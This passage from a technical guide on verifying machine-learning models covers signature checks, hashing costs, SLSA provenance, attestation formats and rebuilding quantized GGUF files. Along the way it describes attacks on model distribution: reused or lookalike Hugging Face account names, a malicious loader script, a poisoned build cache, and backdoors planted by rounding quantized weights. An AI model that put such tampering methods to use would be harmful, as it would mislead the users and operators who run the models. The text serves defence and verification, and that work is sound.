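Because the check runs in an init container, Kubernetes accepts the pod before verifying the model, and the pod fails to start if the check fails. A project contributor, font, proposed refusing the request at admission instead, as Sigstore's Policy Controller already does for container images. This is hard with ordinary files because the cluster would have to hash 140 GB before answering the request.

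Checking a model's signature at admission becomes practical if the team packages the model in the OCI format, the standard format for container images. The foundation that hosts Kubernetes has a specification for this called ModelPack (CNCF, 2025), and Kubernetes can mount such a package as a volume. An OCI package has a short manifest that lists the digest of each part. The signature covers the manifest's digest, so the admission check needs only a few kilobytes. The machine that runs the pod then downloads the model and compares each part with its digest in the manifest.

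Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built a working example with Kyverno, a program that enforces rules at admission. His rules require that:

- the model comes from the cluster's own registry, and the request names it by digest rather than by a tag that somebody could move;
- the operator's key signed it;
- it has a bill of materials (a list of what the model consists of) signed with the same key;
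- the bill declares the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

The test creates seven pods, and Kyverno has to admit one and refuse each of the other six for the particular rule it breaks. One of the refused models has a valid signature from the trusted key but a GPL licence. Testing the reason for each refusal is a good idea because a misspelled registry name would make Kyverno refuse every model, good or bad.

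Rules like these apply only to models that a pod mounts as OCI volumes. A container that downloads weights after it starts would bypass them, so the team also has to restrict network access. Mikhalev's cluster, for example, has no route to the internet. The admission check also doesn't cover changes to the unpacked files on the machine's disk. To detect those, the team could use the securesign fork's `--local-model` option at each start to compare the local files with a signed OCI package.

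### How long hashing takes

Verification time is mostly hashing time. If the program reads and hashes at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

time = size ÷ the smaller of (read speed) and (cores × hash speed per core)

Assume that one processor core hashes 2 GB per second with SHA-256 if the processor has special instructions for it, and 0.4 GB per second if not. The example model has seven large weight files, so seven cores can each take one. The times for 140 GB are then:

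| Storage | One core, no special instructions | One core | Seven cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disk, 0.2 GB/s | 700 s | 700 s | 700 s |
| Network storage, 1 GB/s | 350 s | 140 s | 140 s |
| Fast solid-state drive, 5 GB/s | 350 s | 70 s | 28 s |

More cores help only when the storage is fast. A program that finishes reading before it starts hashing on one core takes 98 seconds on the fast drive instead of 70.

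A 2024 benchmark from Sigstore suggests that the parallel figure is realistic. It lists 1.8 seconds to verify a 14 GB model, which at the same rate would be 18 seconds for 140 GB. That rate is nearly 8 GB per second, so the files were probably already in memory.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) gives a longer estimate of "several minutes" for a 100 GB model on a CPU. But it also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each, which works out to only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

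Half a minute hardly matters when a server runs for weeks, but it matters more when a service adds servers to handle a rush of users. If ten servers share network storage that delivers 1 GB per second in total, loading the model on all of them takes over 23 minutes. Verifying first doubles that, unless each server has enough spare memory to keep the files between the check and the load.

The verifier has to use the hash function that the signer chose, so it can't switch to a faster one. A team that signs its own copy can choose BLAKE3 for its speed.

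### Hashing on the GPU

*Sentry*, the system by Gan and Ghodsi, loads the model onto the graphics processor (GPU) and hashes it there. The model has to go to the GPU anyway, so the server reads it from storage only once and runs the same bytes it checked.

An ordinary SHA-256 calculation can't use a GPU well, because each step needs the result of the previous one and a GPU is fast only when thousands of threads work at once. Sentry therefore builds digests in two other ways.

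The first is a Merkle tree. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block in its own thread. It then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, halving the number of digests each round until one is left. This final digest changes if any block changes. GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 GB, has about a million blocks and needs about twenty rounds.

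The second is lattice hashing. Sentry hashes each block to 64 bytes, treats these as 32 numbers of 16 bits, and adds up the results for all blocks, position by position:

digest = h(1, block 1) + h(2, block 2) + … + h(k, block k), with each position modulo 2¹⁶

Addition gives the same result in any order, so the GPU can add each digest as soon as it is ready. But Sentry must hash each block's number along with its content, or an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the sum. If one block changes, Sentry subtracts its old digest and adds the new one. Adding digests is especially useful for datasets, because people add and remove records and training shuffles them.

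However, a sum of block digests is easier to attack than a Merkle tree. An attacker who can alter many blocks can search for a combination whose digests add up to the signed value. A 140 GB model has about 17 million blocks, and 64 bytes is short for a sum of this kind. The Merkle tree therefore looks like the safer choice for models.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry on a GPU with Python's standard hashing library on a CPU. Hashing GPT2-XL took up to 26 seconds on the CPU, depending on the hash function. The largest speedup was 269 times, for GPT2-XL with a Merkle tree built on SHA3. With SHA-256, the OMS default, the best speedup on the same GPU was about 30 times, because the CPU's special instructions for SHA-256 made the baseline faster. An A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52 times. The CPU baseline hashed the model as one serial stream, although the test machine had 64 cores, so a parallel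 CPU program would narrow the gap.

Memory use depends on how Sentry handles the model's layers, which PyTorch scatters across GPU memory. The simplest version first copies them into one continuous block, so it needs twice the memory, which would be 280 GB for the example model. A version that hashes the layers in place needs only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL and is the fastest in most tests. A third version produces a digest for every layer, which is useful when fine-tuning has changed only some of them.

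The example team couldn't simply switch to Sentry. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model in the tests was a sixteenth the size of the team's. Its digest covers the weights in memory and won't match the file digests in an OMS manifest, so the publisher would have to sign the model with Sentry as well. The team would still have to check the tokenizer, configuration and code in the usual way.

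Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs want to go further and combine GPU hashing with hardware attestation, so that a processor can attest to the check itself. The attestation depends on a secure link between processor and GPU that they describe as a future capability. They promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but this can be true only of data already on the GPU. Each gigabyte takes 31 milliseconds to reach the GPU at the 32 GB per second they give for the connection.

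The paper's sample code still has the gap that the design is meant to close. The loader reads and hashes the model file, then calls PyTorch, which opens the file again, so the file could change between the check and the load. Code adapted from the sample can avoid this by passing the checked bytes to PyTorch instead.

### How verification goes wrong

| Problem | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
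| The script accepts any valid signer | It doesn't: an attacker's own signature passes | Fix the identity and provider, and test with a wrong one |
| The directory contains an extra file | The check fails by default, but passes with `--ignore_unsigned_files` | Leave the option off and verify a clean directory |
| The ignored paths are too broad | The check passes; the list in the signature shows what it skipped | Reject any list that includes a file the model server reads |
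| The download is incomplete | The check fails on missing or different files, often tiny Git LFS pointers | Download again before suspecting an attack |
| A file changes after the check | The log shows a successful check | Use read-only storage, or hash the bytes in memory |
| An attacker takes over or imitates an account name | The model loads normally unless the team fixed the signer | Fix the signer and the exact release |
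| The signed files contain malicious code | The check passes | Scan the files and restrict their formats |

According to Sigstore, version 1.1 added the option to ignore unsigned files. This is convenient when a hub or a colleague has added a harmless file to the model directory. But the directory may hold weights in several formats, and some programs load whichever they find first. An attacker who can't alter the signed weights could add a second set in another format, hoping that the program loads it instead.

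*Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, a draft change by ralphbean, would add signature and attestation files to the list of paths ignored by default, including every file whose name ends in `.sig`. This is harmless as long as no program loads such a file as part of the model.

### Reused and lookalike names

On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name and a model name. When an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this.

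In the simpler case, a developer deletes its account and the model disappears, so programs that load the model by name stop working. The attacker then registers the deleted account's name and uploads an altered model at the old address. The programs work again, but they now load the altered model.

The other case is harder to notice because no outage precedes the attack. A developer moves its model to a new account, perhaps after a merger, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one. The developer later deletes the old account. The redirect keeps working until an attacker registers the old name. Programs that use the old address then get the attacker's model.

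Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned account names and uploaded models that opened a connection back to their server. On both platforms, deploying the model gave them access to the environment that ran it. They reported the problem in February 2025 to Google, which now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found reusable names in the code of thousands of open-source projects.

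A team that accepts only the original developer's signing identity is safe from this, since the new owner of the account can't sign with it. This protection is weaker if the signing identity is the hub account itself, because a hub that confirms signers' identities by account name and lets people reuse names may allow the new owner to sign as the old one. The team can also request a specific revision of the model by its commit hash, which the attacker's repository won't contain.

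An attacker can also use a lookalike account name, which doesn't require a deleted account. In May 2026 someone published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under the account name Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy had a nearly identical model card and included a script, `loader.py`, that installed software for stealing passwords and other data on Windows machines. The page showed 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, though the attacker had almost certainly inflated both numbers. Popularity on a hub is therefore poor evidence that a model is genuine. The attacker could also have signed the copy, and only a verifier who required the signature to be OpenAI's would have noticed.

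### Why signed models still need scanning

A signature check doesn't test what the files do when loaded. Some models come in Python's pickle format, which can run a program as the file loads. Others need Python code from the model's directory. If an attacker breaks into a developer's computer and adds malicious code to such a model before the developer signs it, the signature will be valid and the code will run on every server that verifies and loads the model.

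A scanner looks for such instructions and for known malware. It should cover the whole directory, not only the weights, because the malware in the Privacy Filter copy started from a script next to the model. The team can reduce the risk further by accepting only formats such as safetensors, which store numbers and no code.

Scanners miss new attack techniques and don't show who made a file, so they can't replace the signature check. The team can scan the example model when it arrives and record the result with the root digest. The team then only has to confirm at each server start that the digest hasn't changed. It should rescan the model periodically, since a newer scanner may recognise something the first one missed.

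### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a "Signed" badge on the web page and a matching column in the command-line listing. Users still have to verify the signature themselves by downloading the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then running the open-source tool. The instructions fetch the certificate from the same service as the model, so a careful team confirms the certificate once through a different channel and keeps that copy. The published command also lacks the word `certificate` after `verify`, without which current versions of the tool expect a Sigstore signature.

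OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Google's Kaggle signs models automatically. A developer uploads a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it with the uploader's account identity, verifies the signature, and displays the result. This could get far more models signed than asking each developer to install a tool. But the signature can't reveal tampering that happened before the upload, and anyone who takes over a Kaggle account could sign models as its owner.

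Since June 2026, automated jobs can publish models to Hugging Face without a stored password or token, according to the company's *Changelog* (2026). The hub confirms the job's identity in much the same way as Sigstore does. This makes a developer's access harder to steal, but it gives downloaders no signature to check. None of the changes listed for May and June 2026 adds model signing.

A default check would be most effective in the libraries that load models, because nearly everyone uses them. When Sigstore launched version 1.0 of the signing tool, it proposed adding verification to PyTorch and TensorFlow as well as to the hubs. For now, each team has to build verification into its own loading process.

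Nobody seems to have measured what share of public models are signed. For source code, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.9 billion commits, the recorded changes in code repositories, and found that 17.59% were signed. The share for models is probably lower, because developers have been able to sign commits for far longer than models.

Researchers could get a partial count of signed models by searching Sigstore's public log, using the queryable copy that Sigstore provides, for the identities of known model publishers. They would miss models that publishers sign with ordinary certificates, as NVIDIA does, and would struggle to tell models from other software because the log entries leave out the signed statement.

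## Recording how a model was made

Suppose the example team fine-tunes its 70-billion-parameter model on its own customer support conversations and signs the new weights itself. A year later, an auditor asks which conversations the team used and which base model it started from. The team can't answer either question from the signature and needs a provenance attestation. It should produce one during the fine-tuning run, because it can't reliably work out the training data from the weights afterwards.

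### The in-toto statement

A provenance attestation uses the same in-toto statement format as a model signature, with a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. Its predicate describes the training run, whereas a model signature's predicate lists files.

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* has verifiers match an attestation's subject by digest alone. The name is optional, and renaming a model doesn't separate it from its attestations. A subject can have several digests from different algorithms, and a match on any one is enough, so the producer and consumer must agree on which algorithms to accept. If the consumer accepted MD5, for which attackers can make two files with the same digest, adding a stronger digest would give no protection.

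The usual predicate type for provenance comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which also defines levels for how hard the provenance is to forge.

### What each SLSA level requires

The current version of SLSA is 1.2, released in November 2025 and backwards compatible with 1.1 (SLSA, 2025). It adds a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. A team can apply that track to its training scripts, but most training data comes from elsewhere. The Build Track covers the training run. Older articles mention SLSA levels 1 to 4, which belong to an earlier scheme with a single track.

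SLSA's *Build* overview describes four levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

| Level | New requirements | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | The producer follows a consistent process. The platform generates provenance, possibly incomplete or unsigned, and the producer distributes it. | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
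| L2 | The build runs on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the provenance. Consumers check that it is authentic. | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform stops runs from influencing one another and keeps its signing key away from the producer's build steps. | Tampering during the build |

SLSA concedes that forging L2 provenance may be easy for someone who deliberately attacks the platform. At L3 it should be beyond most attackers.

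### Which levels a training run can reach

The example team can reach L1 with a few lines of code that record the details of each run. For L2, the run has to take place on a hosted platform, not a workstation. SLSA allows the platform's infrastructure to be dedicated or shared, so a company's own cluster can qualify. The provenance must come from the control plane, the part of the platform that starts jobs and that the trainer can't change, so a training script that signs its own account of the run isn't enough.

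L3 is harder to meet because the platform must create a fresh environment for each run, and no run may alter what another reads. A cluster does not meet L3 if every job imports PyTorch from a folder that researchers can write to, since someone could repeat the tampering alleged at ByteDance. Starting each job from a container with a fixed digest prevents much of this problem.

Long runs cause another problem, because L3 provenance has to list every outside parameter that influenced the run. Over several weeks, engineers may lower the learning rate, skip a bad batch of data or go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). If they log in to the machine to do this, the provenance is incomplete. The platform could accept such changes only as recorded requests, or treat each restart as a new run with the checkpoint as an input. The second approach also lets the platform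 detect an altered checkpoint, if it hashes each one when saving it and again when a job loads it. Maruseac told OpenSSF about interns who altered a checkpoint from which another intern's job then restarted.

L3 doesn't require the team to cut the run off from the network, or to show that a second run gives the same bytes. Matching bytes would often be hard to show, because training on GPUs often produces slightly different weights each time.

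A team can also formally meet the requirements for L3 without recording the training at all. SLSA lets an L3 build call a remote service outside the platform's trust boundary. Suppose a workflow on an L3 platform sends the fine-tuning job to a rented GPU cluster and collects the finished weights. The platform can truthfully attest that the workflow ran, but it didn't monitor the training, and somebody on the rented cluster could have tampered with the training.

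### A provenance attestation for the fine-tuned model

If the team's cluster writes the provenance, a shortened version might look like this, with made-up digests:

```json
{
  "_type": ".../Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "example-70b-support",
      "digest": { "sha256": "c81f5e..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": ".../provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": ".../fine-tune/v1",
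      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "team/finetune",
        "ref": "refs/heads/main",
        "baseModel": "example-70b",
        "dataset": "support-chats-may",
        "learningRate": "0.00001",
        "epochs": "2",
        "seed": "17"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "code",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "4d09ab..." } },
        { "name": "base-model",
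          "digest": { "sha256": "7be04c..." } },
        { "name": "dataset",
          "digest": { "sha256": "a2f6d0..." } },
        { "name": "container",
          "digest": { "sha256": "93c7e1..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": ".../training-cluster" },
      "metadata": { "invocationId": "run-0412" },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "training-log",
          "digest": { "sha256": "0b77d4..." } }
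      ]
    }
  }
}
```

- `subject` holds the root digest of the new weights and the files that go with them.
- `buildType` refers to a description of the procedure, which explains how to read the parameters.
- `externalParameters` are the choices open to whoever starts the run. SLSA treats them as untrusted, so the consumer has to check each one and should reject any it doesn't recognise.
- `resolvedDependencies` gives the exact version of each input. The branch `main` changes over time, but the commit doesn't. Even at L3 this list is best effort, so the run may have used something that isn't on it.
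- `builder.id` identifies the platform, including the people who run it. The consumer should accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. Otherwise anyone with a trusted key could sign provenance in the cluster's name.
- `byproducts` is for files that may help in a later investigation.

SLSA recommends keeping the external parameters few and simple. If the team moved the learning rate, number of epochs and seed into a file in the repository, the commit would cover them and consumers would have three fewer values to check.

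The auditor can trace the fine-tuned model back to the original model because the base-model digest is the root digest from that model's signature. The dataset digest is useful only while someone keeps the data. If the team deletes the conversations to protect its customers' privacy, nobody can check the digest against them.

### Who observed each field

The cluster signs the whole attestation, but it may not have observed everything in it.

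| Field | Who can observe it | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | The platform, if it fetches the code itself | The code downloads more code while it runs |
| Base-model digest | The platform, if it supplies the files; otherwise only the training script | The script loads other weights |
| Dataset digest | The platform, if it supplies the files; otherwise only the training script | The script skips records or adds others |
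| Container digest | The platform, which starts the container | The script installs other packages after the start |
| Hyperparameters | The platform, if it passes them to the job | The script overrides them |
| Output digest | The training script, or the platform when the job ends | The script copies in finished weights from elsewhere |
| Builder and run number | The platform | An administrator falsifies them |

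SLSA lets the job itself report the output digest, even at L3. Having the platform compute the digest instead would help less than it might seem, because a malicious script could still copy finished weights into the output folder for the platform to hash. Either way, the provenance shows only that a job with this code output these weights. To conclude that the job trained them, a consumer has to read the code at the recorded commit.

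Under L3, anyone attempting a model swap like the one alleged at ByteDance would need code that fetches or copies the other model, and a reviewer could find that code.

### Typed, observed or backed by hardware

The same dataset digest can be weak or strong evidence depending on how it got into the attestation.

The trainer might type the record of how a model was made into a file and sign the file. The record could still be wrong, because the trainer might copy the digest from an earlier run by accident or enter false information to satisfy an auditor.

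It is better if the platform fetches the dataset, hashes it, gives the job read-only access and signs the provenance with a key that the trainer can't reach. The trainer then can't change the digest, although the platform's administrators still can.

Trusted hardware can reduce the dependence on administrators. The run takes place in a trusted execution environment, which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, and the processor signs a measurement of the software inside. A consumer who has examined that software and knows that it hashes its inputs correctly can rely on the digest without trusting the administrators, but still has to trust the processor's manufacturer. Even then, the digest doesn't show that the conversations are genuine or that the team had permission to use them.

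### Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, present a prototype from Intel Labs that combines provenance with trusted hardware. It works in five steps:

1. A client program next to the training job hashes every input and has a verification service check it.
2. The job runs in a trusted execution environment. The client follows changes to the data, weights and settings.
3. At the end, the client collects the digests of the inputs and outputs with the hardware evidence, and signs them with a key generated inside the environment.
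4. It includes the digest of each verified input's own attestation. The attestations thus form a chain from data preparation to deployment.
5. It sends the result to a transparency log, which also stores known good digests for models and software.

A verifier first checks the signatures and digests, then the hardware evidence, and then follows the chain as far back as its policy requires. The prototype connects to Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes, so the training code needed little change. It writes its records in the C2PA format and stores them in a modified version of Sigstore's log.

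The two case studies are small. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a BERT language model. In the other, they fine-tuned a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel Xeon processors. Its base models were Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Training overhead stayed under 8% in all tests, and most of it came from generating the records. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to half.

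At 8%, a ten-day run would take about 19 hours longer. But Spoczynski and colleagues call their measurements preliminary, and a single upper limit from models of this size is weak evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model. The example team would probably also need two features that the prototype doesn't yet have: full GPU coverage, which the paper leaves to future hardware support, and coordination of trusted environments across several machines.

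A working group at OpenSSF is extending Atlas and connecting it to the OMS format, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). The group is also studying how to apply SLSA to models, which usually go through more steps than ordinary software.

### Ultralytics: valid attestations on malicious releases

Ultralytics is a Python package for running and training image-recognition models. In December 2024 attackers released four versions of it that mined cryptocurrency. The project used trusted publishing, which lets a particular automated workflow upload to the package index PyPI without a stored password. Its releases normally came with attestations.

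The attackers poisoned a cache used by the project's build workflow, which then built and published the first two malicious versions with valid attestations. They uploaded the other two with an old API token that nobody had revoked. Those versions had no attestations, and PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) found no matching activity in the source repository.

The attestations on the first two versions were also accurate. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that PyPI's attestations record which trusted publisher uploaded a file, and the right publisher did upload these. SLSA build provenance would have added the repository, commit and workflow, but probably not the poisoned cache. SLSA's format doesn't record how a build uses the platform's caches, and relies on the platform to protect those caches from tampering. L3 explicitly requires that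 no build can add false entries to a cache used by another build.

Attestations helped investigators of the Ultralytics attack by showing that the first packages had come through the workflow, so the malicious code had to be in the repository or had entered during the build. Ultralytics said that the attack had bypassed PyPI's signing, but Gooding (2024), in *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*, calls this claim unfounded. PyPI expects attestations to help users too, once installation tools record the expected provenance and detect when it is missing.

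If the example team accepts only models with an attestation from its own training cluster, it will refuse a model that someone uploads with a stolen token, but it will still accept a model from a job that read a poisoned cache. To prevent that, the team has to stop other jobs from writing to the caches that training uses, such as stored copies of processed data. It should also revoke old upload tokens once the automated process works.

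### A gate for training and release claims

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose checking signed claims every time a model or another component enters a trusted environment, whether for training, fine-tuning or deployment. They call the checkpoint a promotion gate and list six claims about training and six about release:

| Training claims | Release claims |
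|---|---|
| Datasets, their versions and how the run sampled them | Name, version and digest |
| Training code, settings files and commits | File format, such as one that can't run code |
| Software libraries and container | Whether the model comes with its own code |
| Hyperparameters and random seeds | Results of malware and package scans |
| Type of processor and driver versions | Results of basic tests |
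| Start and end times, log checksum and output digests | Permissions the model needs, such as network access |

The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and records why. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code as it loads. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team can then convert the model to a safer format or obtain provenance for it. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

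Quarantine makes the proposal more practical, since many public models lack signed provenance and a gate that blocked them all would leave a team with little to use. But people have to decide what to do with each quarantined model. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how much work this takes and how much delay the gate adds. They also plan to test the gate on a replayed attack on PyTorch's packages, malicious models from Hugging Face and backdoored models. Their position paper does not yet report any results.

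The proposal also doesn't specify who must write the training claims. Each claim is tied to the model's digest, so nobody can move it to another model, but a trainer could still type in all six. The example team could close this gap by requiring the training cluster to sign the claims.

### Bills of materials

This proposal puts the release claims in a CycloneDX ML-BOM. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats for software bills of materials, and CycloneDX's ML-BOM and SPDX's AI profile extend them to models and datasets. A bill of materials for the fine-tuned model might list its base model, dataset, libraries and licences, whereas a provenance attestation describes the run that produced the model from its inputs.

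In a draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's lineage as metadata without cryptographic verification. The team can add a signature by putting the bill of materials into an in-toto statement. But a signature doesn't show that the list is complete or that the model was trained on the dataset it names, because someone may have filled in the list from memory months after training.

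An inventory is still useful for finding a library with a known flaw or a dataset with the wrong licence. Maruseac would like teams to generate it from signed provenance instead of searching spreadsheets afterwards. He suggests GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that links such records. If a dataset has to be withdrawn, GUAC could list the models in production that depend on it.

### Too many attestation files

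The fine-tuned model now has a signature, a provenance attestation and a bill of materials, and other people will add more evidence. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean describes how evidence accumulates for a model with two files. The producer adds the same three kinds of evidence. The hub adds its own signature, and a company that downloads the model adds a signature from its security team and a summary of what the team verified. The registry at the company signs the model again, and the company's quality team attaches test results. The model then has eight files of evidence. Maruseac expects models with a long history to have tens of them.

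ralphbean proposes keeping all the evidence in one JSONL file, a text file with a separate JSON document on each line. Each line would hold a complete Sigstore bundle with its own signature, so anyone could add a line without invalidating the others. For models in the OCI format he recommends storing attestations separately and linking them to the model, because adding them to the package would change its digest.

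Somebody can delete a line from the single file and the remaining signatures will still verify. Separate files have the same problem. Consumers can require the attestations they need, but they won't know to require a warning. If a security team adds a line about a backdoor and an attacker removes it, consumers won't notice. They should therefore write rules that require a recent good result, so that a deletion can only make a model fail the check.

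Another difficulty is compatibility with existing tools. In December 2025, Bean (who posts as ralphbean) submitted draft code for the single file in *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*. For compatibility, the code read only the last line when it looked for a signature. If a company added its signature after the developer's, a verifier checking for the developer's signature would have read the company's instead and rejected the model. Bean closed the draft in April 2026 and continued the work in another.

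### Plans for OMS version 2

In July 2026 Maruseac said a single format for all attestations has to be ready before OMS version 2 can come out. The working group hasn't settled on JSONL, partly because of the deletion problem and partly because some tools won't understand every predicate. Version 2 also has to keep supporting today's signatures.

The group has changed its mind about where to put the information. When OpenSSF introduced the specification in June 2025, it planned to embed details such as training data sources and hardware in the signature format. ralphbean later argued for keeping the signature's predicate small and putting such details in separate attestations. This seems the better design, because different people often know about the training data, the scans and the test results, and each can sign what they know.

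Maruseac also wants to sign datasets and the instruction files that AI agents use, such as `AGENTS.md`. The library already treats a model as a collection of files, so it needs little more than a new predicate to record what the files are. With a signed dataset, the example team could check the dataset digest in its provenance against the signed one.

### CoSAI's maturity levels

CoSAI describes three levels at which an organisation can adopt all this:

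1. **Basic artifact integrity.** The producer signs the model as a whole, which ties its contents to the producer's identity.
2. **Signature chaining and lineage.** Signatures also link the model to the things it depends on, such as a base model.
3. **Structured attestations, provenance and policy.** Signed records describe the model's development, properties and compliance in detail, and automated rules check them.

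CoSAI's levels depend mainly on how much an organisation records, whereas SLSA's depend on who generates the record and how hard it is to forge. An organisation could arguably reach CoSAI's third level with attestations typed by the same people who trained the model. The next version may fix this, since CoSAI's members are working on maturity levels that extend SLSA's.

The example team reaches the second level when it signs the fine-tuned model and links it to the signed base model. If it also has the cluster's provenance and a rule that checks it before deployment, it has the main parts of the third level. These steps cover only the team's own work. If the base model's developer signed the files but published no attestations about the training, the team can trace the base model no further than that signature and has to decide whether that is enough.

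## Linking a converted or quantized copy to the signed original

The example team may never load the 140 GB model whose signature it checked. Many teams instead run a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The manual for llama.cpp's *quantize*, a widely used conversion tool, lists a 70-billion-parameter model at 43.1 GB in the popular 4-bit format Q4_K_M. Someone other than the developer usually makes the quantized copy and uploads it to a hub.

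The developer's signature can't verify a converted or quantized copy, because no digest in the signed manifest matches the new file. Verification fails whether a 4-bit copy was made faithfully or altered maliciously.

### What goes into a quantized file

llama.cpp writes models in GGUF, a format that holds the weights, tokenizer and chat template in one file. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe how its most popular quantization methods work. For a 4-bit format, the program divides each tensor (a table of weights) into groups of 32 weights. It picks a scale and a minimum for each group and replaces every weight with a whole number from 0 to 15, so that:

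weight ≈ number × scale + minimum

Suppose the scale is 0.02 and the minimum is −0.15. A weight of 0.034 gives 9.2, which the program rounds to 9, and this converts back to 0.03 when the model runs. The program tries several scales for each group and keeps the one with the smallest error. Eight groups make up a block of 256 weights.

The finished file depends on five inputs:

- the full-precision weights;
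- the recipe, meaning the format of each tensor (a Q4_K_M file mixes several);
- the calibration file, if the converter uses one, which records how much each part of the model matters when it processes sample text;
- the build environment, meaning the release of the quantization program, the compiler, the type of processor and the floating-point settings;
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

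### Why the converter's signature is not enough

The converter can sign the 4-bit copy with the same tool the developer used. That signature shows who published the copy, but a dishonest converter can also sign a backdoored one. If the converter adds an attestation that names the original, users still have to trust the converter that the copy was made from it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* that a converter can cheat by rounding selected weights in the wrong direction. In the example above, it would store 10 instead of 9, and the weight would become 0.05 when converted back. The file is still valid, and nobody could spot the change by looking at the copy alone.

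To check the copy without trusting the converter, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results. Software projects call this a reproducible build. More than 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a Linux system, are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt.

### What popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai, in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (October 2026), measured how often publishers of quantized models disclose enough for others to rebuild them. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, dropped two that had no GGUF weights, and examined one file from each of the rest. They checked whether an outsider could get the source weights and any calibration file, and whether the publisher had recorded the build environment and the version of the program used to make the file. None of the 198 files met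 all these conditions.

| What an outsider can find | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any calibration file, counting weights in the declared base model's repository | 148 |
| The same, but with a full-precision GGUF in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or floating-point setting of the build | 0 |

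The figure of 148 is an upper bound, because the declared base of a fine-tuned model may be its parent rather than the weights the converter used. Most of the 19 cards follow two publishers' templates. A typical card, bartowski's for *granite-4.2-8b-GGUF*, names release b10603 and links to IBM's original.

A score of zero was almost inevitable, since GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. The score measures only whether that environment is disclosed, and Liu and Tsai stress that the files may still be possible to rebuild. A verifier can guess the environment, rebuild the file, and accept it if every byte matches, because a match is very unlikely to happen by chance. Liu and Tsai did this for at least three of the 198 files but did not determine how many of the others can be rebuilt.

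### Rebuilding eight files

The two researchers tried to rebuild eight of bartowski's files, a Q4_K_M and an 8-bit Q8_0 copy of each of four Qwen models. With only the information on the model cards, including the published calibration files, they reproduced one file, the Q8_0 copy of the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. To reproduce most of the others, they needed two more details.

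One was the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor. For the three newer models, bartowski had stored some tensors more precisely than llama.cpp's standard Q4_K_M setting does. The model card omits this, but the file's header lists every tensor's format, so a verifier can copy the recipe from there. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 quantized versions of the smallest model that bartowski offers. They reproduced all of them with the recipe, but none from the format's name alone.

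The other was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. To calculate a × b + c, a processor can round after the multiplication and again after the addition, or it can multiply and add in one operation and round once. For example, with three significant digits, the result of 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 depends on when the rounding happens. The product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. A difference like this can make the program choose a different scale for a group of weights, which changes the stored numbers.

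The smallest model's Q4_K_M file has 335 tensors. The number that matched depended on both details:

| Build | Standard recipe | bartowski's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| arm64, default settings | 140 | 193 |
| arm64, contraction off | 260 | 335 |
| x86, either setting | 260 | 335 |

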